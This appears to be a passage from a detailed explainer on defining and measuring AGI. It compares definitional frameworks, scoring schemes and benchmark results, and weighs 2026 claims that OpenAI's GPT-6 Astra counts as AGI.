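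OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous" systems but doesn't specify how autonomous they must be. Google DeepMind's researchers grade autonomy on a separate scale in their "Levels of AGI" framework. Aguilera Briones accepts a definition that either requires autonomy or excludes it, as long as it does so explicitly, because otherwise a judge can't tell whether work done under constant prompting counts. An explainer can address this in one sentence, for example by saying that AGI could carry out long projects by itself, whether or not its owners allowed it to.

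### Three difficult cases

All four kinds of definition would exclude a pocket calculator, but they differ on systems that are strong in one way and weak in another.

| Definition by | Brilliant at research but can't run a small shop | Fleet of narrow systems that replaces most office work | Very able but too costly to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | Probably not AGI | Probably not AGI | AGI |
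| Economic work | Not AGI | AGI by some counts of "most" | AGI if only quality matters |
| Capacity to learn | Depends on whether it could learn to run the shop | Not AGI | AGI for Chollet, doubtful for Bennett |
| Effect on the world | Transformative if its discoveries change enough | Possibly transformative | Not transformative while it stays unused |

Todd describes a mild version of the first case, in which models from early 2026 answered scientific questions at expert level but were worse than almost anyone at managing a vending machine when a customer tried to cheat them. If the research system fails at shopkeeping only because it cannot physically stack shelves, the failure does not count under a cognitive definition. But if it is fooled by every dishonest supplier and loses track of its stock after a week, the same weaknesses would undermine its work as a landlord, a buyer or a hospital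 manager, and it would fall well short of "nearly all".

Bennett's phrase "artificial scientist" suggests that this system is AGI, but his full definition probably excludes it. A human scientist who took over a shop would make mistakes for a month and then learn to run it, so a system that never improved at the job would adapt less generally than a scientist. Such a system may also be less likely than it sounds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) finds that human scientists are still ahead of AI in flexibility, social intelligence and recognising which questions are important. A machine that caught up in all three would have much of the ability a shopkeeper needs.

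The office fleet might consist of one program for invoices, one for contracts and thousands of others. Each is narrow, so no single system is AGI under a cognitive definition. If a dispatcher program sent every request to the right specialist, the fleet would look like one general system to users, but it would still have to handle far more than office work to reach "nearly all". The charter uses the plural "systems", so the fleet could qualify as a group. Whether office work is "most" of the economy depends on how it is measured, and its share would be larger by wages than by number of workers. The fleet clearly fails on learning, because it can't process a new kind of tax form until engineers build another program.

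Suppose an AI does any mental task as well as the best expert but uses $10,000 of computing for each hour of human work it replaces. Hinton's definition doesn't include cost, so the system is AGI. The charter doesn't include it either, but Todd reads "outperform" as meaning that you would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job, and hardly anyone would at that price. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this ambiguity by capping the cost at five times that of human labour. Bennett's idea of adaptability includes energy use, so he might not call the system AGI, whereas Chollet's measure includes practice and prior knowledge but not electricity.

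Goldfeder and colleagues expect people not to use models that cost too much, so such a model might have no effect on the economy for years. If its price fell a thousandfold, it would become AGI under a definition that includes cost, even though it had learned nothing new. The price matters to readers who want to know whether a business will use AI, but it doesn't affect whether the machine can do the work.

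### What speaks for each kind in a public explainer

A cognitive definition is the best choice for the main sentence of a general page. It matches how Wikipedia, METR and Hinton describe AGI, so readers of several pages will find roughly the same idea, and they can understand it without economics or mathematics. LawAI says that terms such as AGI have the advantage of being familiar, and that using them lets the public debate the goals AI companies say they are pursuing. Testers can also check whether a system meets a cognitive definition before it has affected people's lives.

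An economic definition suits a page about jobs because it addresses what those readers want to know. The writer should specify what "most" is a share of, which year's work is included and whether the AI has to be affordable. "AI that could do the work behind more than half of all wages paid in 2025, at no more than the cost of a person" is less elegant than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but an economist could start testing it.

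The ability to learn helps explain to daily chatbot users why a wide range of skills may not be enough for AGI. A new colleague gets to know the customers and stops repeating mistakes within a few weeks, and readers can compare that with their own experience of AI. The universal intelligence formula doesn't belong in a public explanation because readers couldn't use it to judge any system.

Defining AGI by its effects keeps attention on how AI changes people's lives, which may matter more to them than whether one machine is general. This kind of definition works best when it is labeled "transformative AI" and includes a note that narrow systems could transform the economy before AGI exists.

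## Setting the bar: which people, which tasks and how well

Two testers could both accept Hinton's definition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, because one might compare the system with shop assistants and the other with surgeons, or one might set ten-minute tasks and the other projects that take months. Anyone who writes "human-level" has to specify which people and tasks they mean, whether physical tasks count, how long the tasks take, which tools the people and the system may use, how slow or expensive the system may be, and what share of the tasks it must pass.

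### DeepMind's levels of AGI

The best-known scheme for settling some of these questions comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by level, much as engineers grade self-driving cars, instead of setting a single threshold. From level 2 up, it rates performance by percentile, so a system at the 90th percentile does a task better than about 90% of the comparison group.

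| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
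| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A system's level depends on how well it does most tasks, so it may do a few tasks much better than its level suggests. In 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging overall. A revision in September 2025 renamed level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 examples. The table is therefore poor evidence of what systems can do in late 2026.

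Morris and colleagues think level 2 is the closest match for many existing definitions of AGI, but they place the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. Many researchers could therefore consider a system AGI even though it fell well short of OpenAI's definition.

Aguilera Briones finds that a graded scale makes it harder to change the criteria after the fact than a single yes-or-no threshold does. But the percentiles need to be defined more precisely, and DeepMind has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, which is a concern because it would be grading its own products.

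The table also has only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees too. They propose five levels, above a zero for systems that can't do anything:

- Level 1: one specific task, such as a single game.
- Level 2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- Level 3: several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work.
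- Level 4: most domains of human cognitive work.
- Level 5: every human cognitive task in every domain.

They put AlphaGo at level 1 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT at level 3, a difference that matters for predicting a system's effects. The most common definition of AGI falls between levels 4 and 5, because "nearly all" is more than most and less than all. Their scale doesn't specify how well a system must perform in a domain for that domain to count, so it can supplement DeepMind's percentiles but can't replace them.

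Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, by how people and the system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | General AI likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1: Tool | The person is in control and automates minor steps | Grammar checker | None needed; narrow AI is enough |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Emerging |
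| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Competent |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person gives guidance | Scientific discovery | Expert |
| 5: Agent | The AI works by itself | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional or superintelligence |

The owner of a system can always choose a lower level of autonomy than its ability allows. The level names are confusing because "Expert" is level 3 for performance and level 4 for autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that most products known as agents are not fully autonomous, so they would fall short of the level named "Agent". It also describes a rival scale on which the "consultant" is the human user. A page that reports a system as "level 3" therefore has to name the scale.

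### Which people

DeepMind's percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For a task in written English, for example, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group changes with the task, so a system has to match the typical accountant at accounting, the typical barrister at law and the typical translator at translating Portuguese. If the tasks come from many professions, no human would qualify as even a Competent AGI.

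*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a web post from July 2025, criticizes definitions of this kind because people are the standard example of general intelligence, yet nearly all of them would fail. The post argues that "anything a human can do" sounds like an ordinary standard but includes whatever Einstein could do. People then call AGI distant because no model meets a threshold that they themselves don't meet. The post would apply "strong AGI" to a system that does everything an average person can do on a computer, and keep "superintelligence" for one that equals the best humans.

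Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" when compared fairly. The dispute is largely about which standards are reasonable.

Todd replies that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists. For example, almost none of the world's adults could translate any of a Finnish contract, so a program that knew only fifty words of Finnish would beat the typical adult, but no law firm would want to use it.

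Todd's reply is convincing for skilled work but matters less for tasks that almost everyone practises, such as planning a birthday party, because the typical adult is already skilled at them. As a compromise, a reader's comment under the July 2025 post suggests comparing the system with a typical person who has had a month of training. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, but they could learn to play passably in that time, and we would expect the same of an AGI. A month is too short to learn surgery or law, though, so this standard is still well below Todd's.

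Even Google DeepMind doesn't always use the same group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This suits their aim of testing basic abilities, such as attention and memory, that aren't specific to any profession. But "better than half of the people in DeepMind's comparison group" could now mean two quite different standards, depending on which group is used.

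### Which tasks

Morris and colleagues require a wide range of non-physical tasks but don't list them. They insist on including metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks, and to choose them for their value to people rather than for how easy they are to mark.

Burnell and colleagues instead divide the mind into ten abilities: perception, producing output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social understanding. The list makes it harder to leave out something important, since a test made up of school exams would obviously lack social understanding. But they admit that researchers have yet to show how each ability relates to success at real tasks. Good tests are also scarce for several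 of the ten, including learning and attention.

Whether to include physical tasks is a separate choice. Morris and colleagues say these make a system more general but aren't required for AGI. Burnell and colleagues are less clear, because they count controlling a body or robot as one way of producing output. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) makes physical work essential, so a system without a body would not reach any of its five levels, however good it was at office work. The levels run from robots that reliably do a single job, such as grasping an object, to all-purpose robots that can meet a wide range of people's daily needs.

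### How long the tasks take

Richard Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a web post from 2023, builds a definition around the length of tasks, since a system can do short ones well and still fail at long ones. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. The letter t stands for any length of time:

- A 1-second AGI recognises objects in pictures and answers trivia questions.
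- A 1-minute AGI answers questions about a short text or looks up a fact.
- A 1-hour AGI sits exams, writes short articles and does most individual office tasks, such as giving a legal opinion.
- A 1-day AGI negotiates business deals and reviews scientific papers.
- A 1-month AGI supervises large projects, founds a company or becomes proficient in a new field.
- A 1-year AGI does basically everything, because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts.

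The time limit applies to the experts, not the machine. Ngo compares systems with experts for much the same reason as Todd. Most people have so little experience of most tasks that we learn little when a system beats "most humans" at programming. When the post appeared, Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

Readers of the post raised the good objection that tasks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty. A person might take a month to summarise a 10,000-page book or to work out how to design a new kind of laser sensor. The summary mostly requires reading a lot, which computers do quickly, while the designer has to spend the month developing ideas that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but still expected it to master them closer together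 in time than people would otherwise think.

Failing a very long task does not necessarily show that a machine is worse than experts at tasks of that length, because most experts might fail it too. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians would have failed however long they had.

METR's working definition includes expert-level work and months-long projects, so it describes at least a 1-month AGI in Ngo's terms. The common definition only implies long projects. It could name them in a few extra words, and without those, a reader who has only seen a chatbot answer questions may not think of them.

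### Tools, speed and cost

A reader of Todd's essay objected that human ability varies hugely with the tools people have. A mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one, and much more still with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues propose testing an AI together with its built-in tools and giving the human participants the same ones. This is fair, but it can change what the test measures. If both sides can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well they search rather than what they remember.

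Morris and colleagues would choose the human baseline to suit the purpose of the comparison. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person driving a modern car with driver assistance, because that is what it would replace. The same reasoning suggests comparing an AI accountant with a human accountant who uses a spreadsheet.

Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately from ability, partly because speed depends on things like the network connection. They note that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. But for some tasks, speed is part of doing the job. An AI that gave perfect first-aid advice an hour after an emergency call would be worse than a human operator.

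Ngo leaves out computing cost, as Hinton's definition does, because the harder part is usually being able to do the task at all.

### How many tasks it has to pass

DeepMind's levels of AGI require a given performance on "most" tasks. In the paper that defines the levels, Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%. They decline to choose a figure such as 90%, though whether a system counts as AGI can depend on that figure.

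Suppose a tester divides cognitive work into ten equally important domains, with 100% as the level of a typical skilled worker. A system scores 120% in seven of them, including writing, law and programming. It scores 40% at dealing with dishonest people, 20% at learning from experience and 10% at managing long projects. The tester could sum this up in at least four ways:

- It passes seven of the ten domains, or 70%.
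- Its plain average is (7 × 120 + 40 + 20 + 10) / 10 = 91%.
- If no domain can count for more than 100%, its average is (7 × 100 + 40 + 20 + 10) / 10 = 77%.
- Its minimum is 10%.

| Rule | Relevant result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Rounds's bill, "most cognitive tasks" | 70% of domains | Yes |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI, if "most" means over half | 70% of domains | Yes |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI, if the share must be 90% | 70% of domains | No |
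| Hinton's "nearly all", compared with skilled workers | 70% of domains | No |
| METR's working definition | 70% of domains, and very weak on long projects | No |
| Plain average of at least 90% | 91% | Yes |
| Capped average of at least 95% | 77% | No |
| Skilled level in every domain | 10% | No |

The plain average is the most misleading of these figures. If the seven strong scores rose to 133%, the average would reach 100%, although the system would be no better at managing a project. Capping each domain's score prevents this. *A Definition of AGI*, from the Center for AI Safety, uses a capped average. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) discuss that framework in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, and Khoja, who helped write the framework, has forecast when a system will score at least 95%.

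Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that even a capped average lets strengths make up for serious weaknesses. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. With capped scores, this gives our system 62% instead of 77%. Using only the lowest score is stricter still, but Fourati considers this too crude because it ignores all progress outside the weakest domain. Fourati's own measure averages the results of milder and harsher formulas. It lowers the score of GPT-5, a 2025 model, from 58% to 24%, largely because the model scored zero for storing long-term memories.

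The comparison group can matter as much as the formula. If typical adults reached only 10% of the skilled level in every domain, our system would equal or beat them in all ten, so it would count as AGI under Hinton's definition if they were the comparison group. The 10% figure is plausible for law but much too low for learning from experience, where most adults do well.

The scores also don't show whether the system is an Expert on DeepMind's scale. A system that scores 120% might outperform 99 in 100 skilled workers if they are all about equally good, but only 60 in 100 if they vary a lot.

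### Whether "human-level" has a meaning

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed mix of tasks or way to combine the scores. Humans also fail at tasks that are trivial for computers, such as arithmetic with huge numbers, so matching human performance wouldn't show that a system is general in a mathematical sense. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete claim unless it comes with a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance and a limit on resources.

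Majumdar proves that the same system can count as AGI on one mix of tasks but not on another. Suppose AGI requires success at 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds at every task except spotting scams. It passes with 98% if scams make up 2% of the tasks, but fails with 94% if they make up 6%.

Majumdar also writes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can have this effect, but that is true only of a system that barely passes. The system in the example would still pass with scams at 4%, and the proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate.

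Majumdar also shows that no computer program could certify every possible system correctly. This rules out a perfect test, but ordinary tests can still be useful. A driving test, for example, is good evidence that someone can drive, even though it can't prove they will never crash.

A public explainer should say which people an AI system is being compared with, on which tasks, and how well it must do. "Human-level" alone doesn't give readers enough to check a company's claim. The term still has some meaning, because whichever people and tasks we choose, it excludes a chess program and includes a system that beats the best experts at everything. The choice matters for the systems in between, which are the ones people argue about.

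A page could fit most of the settings into one sentence by defining AGI as "AI that can do nearly all the mental tasks people do, including projects that take months, at least as well as people who are practised at them". This specifies the comparison group and the length of the tasks, and "mental" excludes physical work. It leaves open the tools, the cost and the exact share of tasks.

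## Testing a definition on a real system

To check a company's claim that a particular model is AGI, somebody has to choose tasks that fit a definition, give them to the model and decide what counts as passing. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed method for doing this. The group of 33 includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising AI companies; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist whose work on human abilities the paper's scoring relies on.

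### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They mean someone with a good general education, so a system doesn't have to match lawyers at law or surgeons at surgery. Their score leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and they don't intend it to predict which jobs AI will take over.

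The tasks come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. For about a century, psychologists have given people many kinds of mental tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating lists of numbers also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, the two tests probably measure the same ability. McGrew's version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of them, including smell, touch and bodily movement. They arranged the rest into ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

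| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
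| Storing long-term memories | Summarise the ending of a story the user showed it yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; answer questions without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
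| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain covers several narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth ten points: four for finding the rule behind a pattern, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost two points on patterns and the one for adapting, so it scored seven.

There is no official exam, so graders work through the abilities by hand, using the examples in the paper and the best public tests available, and then add up the points. This makes it harder for a company to raise its model's score by training it on the exact questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to reword questions for that reason. However, two graders can give the same model different totals.

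GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, ten of them for handling images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't do at all when tested. Neither model could store new long-term memories. GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. Khoja and Hiscott report that it gave wrong answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test that rewards a model for answering "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought storing memories would take a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

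In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. Todd expected GPT-5.4, released earlier that year, to do better than GPT-5, especially at memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. A page that quotes 57% as the state of AI today is out of date, because that score belongs to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

### Objections to the score

The theory of human abilities doesn't imply that hearing should count as much as memory. Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists developed the theory without AI in mind, but that AI researchers chose the weights, adapted the tests and set the pass mark, so the researchers should disclose those choices. Hendrycks and colleagues disclose theirs, explaining that they used equal weights to reward breadth and accepting that other weights could be reasonable.

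The weights can change the total a lot. If storing memories counted for half of the score and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 32%. If speed didn't count, it would rise to 60%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a rival score for generality that gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A program without a body would get only 50%, even if it were perfect at everything else.

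A total can also hide a serious weakness, as Fourati argued in proposing a measure that penalises uneven scores. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories, and so would forget each day's work. They recommend publishing all ten scores next to the total.

Another objection is that tests designed for people may measure something else in a machine. In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the pattern that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using psychologists' research on this pattern. A psychologist could safely assume that someone excellent at calculus would remember yesterday's conversation. GPT-5 doesn't fit the human pattern, since it has full marks for mathematics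 and none for storing memories.

Khoja and Hiscott give the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the problems as text instead of pictures. A low score from a person with normal eyesight suggests weak reasoning, but a model's low score may mostly reflect trouble recognizing the shapes. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this partly by treating a good result on a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. A grader who suspects that a test measures the wrong thing can use another one.

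The framework doesn't test some abilities. Planning is worth one point, and the example is a puzzle about fitting three European cities into a 14-day trip. A system could solve it and still be unable to organise a real trip in which a flight is cancelled and a hotel doesn't reply to emails. None of the listed tasks involves running a project for months, so a system could score 100% and still not meet METR's working definition of AGI. Todd also suspects that 100% wouldn't be enough, because some of what AGI requires will be hard to turn into a benchmark.

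Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their list isn't exhaustive, that the examples are all in English and that the knowledge questions cover only some subjects. They also explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all ten domains, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would lose points on calculus or on the question about Iran's Guardian Council, so the words "well-educated adult" make the standard sound lower than it is.

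### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman did not present any score of this kind as proof of AGI. Fried reported that he told reporters people might one day look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, and left users to decide whether it qualified. According to Siegler, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test it could pass or fail, and he could have proposed such a test for Astra.

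Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was more definite, writing "AGI has arrived" on 6 September in reply to the head of the firm that built the data centre. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. That financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

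Almost six months earlier, Huang had also said that AGI existed. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that the company wouldn't have to keep its value. If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, unless he had changed his definition.

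According to the AGI Society, neither man gave a definition in September. The Next Web, however, reports that Brockman used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which it attributes to OpenAI's charter. The phrase is actually from a different OpenAI document, and it provides no way to check whether Astra qualifies.

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's public results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The scores were very uneven:

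- 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer
- 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, with tools allowed
- 59.3%, 57.9% and 41.4% on three tests of AI agents, called Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench

We can't tell from these percentages how close Astra is to human level. Hardly anyone could solve even a few of the FrontierMath problems, so 97.6% is far above what most people could do. But a skilled office worker might find 72.6% disappointing on a set of computer tasks, because it means failing more than a quarter of them. OpenAI reported that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld in its simulations, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that scored 65.7%. This is progress,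 but we would need results from people on the same tasks to know whether Astra matches them.

The AGI Society also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. For the Turing test, its table lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. Astra may well do better than those models, but without a direct test, that is an assumption.

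### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, attracted the most attention. The foundation follows François Chollet in judging intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so by its definition an AGI would have to learn every skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win.

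When the benchmark came out earlier in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. The best was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 0.37%. Scores were low partly because the benchmark heavily penalizes extra actions. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%. If the model needs 100, it gets 1%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean a model solved 60% of the games.

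eWeek also reports that every human tester solved every game at the first attempt. This is probably a misunderstanding. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human standard for each level is the median number of actions "among players who completed it", which suggests that some didn't. People can solve all the games, but that doesn't mean each person can.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends its moves back. With the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The other harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so Astra could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts.

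| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the harness that let it keep its reasoning between moves. At low effort, the gap was much bigger, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%. News reports usually compare 62.7% with 99.9%, but those scores come from different effort settings. Effort made almost no difference when Astra could keep its reasoning, so its low scores with the standard harness mainly reflect the reasoning it lost between moves rather than an inability to understand the games.

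It isn't obvious which result is fairer. The human players remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and a person who lost every thought except a few written notes would play badly too. Customers can also use a product that keeps the reasoning. But the standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies on equal terms, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably also be wary of the higher score. They warn that a large working memory can hide a model's inability to store long-term memories, and that this workaround fails when a task takes weeks.

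A tester always measures a model together with a harness. ARC Prize tried a third harness that let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra built separate tools for finding routes, fighting and predicting where the patrols would go. The human players had no such help, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Anyone who quotes a score for Astra should say which harness produced it.

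The comparison with people also depends on the harness. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, but only when it could keep its reasoning. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn a new game of this kind at least as efficiently as a typical person, but it doesn't show how Astra compares with people who are good at puzzles.

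When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that saturation, the point at which scores are too high to tell systems apart, would not prove AGI. It repeated the warning after testing Astra. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a manager who has to calm an angry customer may have neither. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark covers only one part of intelligence, adapting to new problems. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

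On-the-spot reasoning is only a small part of the ten-domain score. If Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 earned it full marks in that domain and its other nine scores matched GPT-5's, its total would be 60%, compared with GPT-5's 57%.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Huang's post drew a quick reply from Gary Marcus, who complained that it contained "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality:

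1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the plot and characters.
2. Do the same for new novels, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
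6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

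If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks, and they don't want ten completely separate systems to do the work. They allow some tailoring for each task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

They describe the first four tasks as ones you might expect ordinary adults to do, the next two as expert work and the last four as the limit of what the best people can do. The first group is harder than that suggests, since the obituaries have to be as good as those in the *New York Times*. A system that passed the first six tasks would still have to pass two of the last four. Almost nobody could do that, so this standard is far above the most common definition of AGI.

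Marcus helped to write the ten-domain definition, but he judged Huang's declaration of AGI by these harder tasks. Forrester, a research and consulting company, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had published the tasks ten months before the definition came out, so the fairer criticism is that he has endorsed two standards and used the more demanding one.

In his first comments on Astra, Marcus called it impressive and added that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* started a discussion of these comments on a physics forum. In December, Marcus said at a technology conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 either, according to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026).

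### Three researchers who disagree about Astra

Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra in his own work, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is a weaker criticism than it sounds under Hinton's definition, because a system that could do everything an experienced researcher does, only faster, would be well on the way to AGI. Goertzel's main objection is the lack of originality, which he judged from the tasks he happened to give it.

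Joscha Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn more from less reading and to answer simple questions without vast computing power. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result meets these expectations only in part. Astra learned new games in fewer actions than most players, but it did so after the largest training run in OpenAI's history, on more than 100,000 chips.

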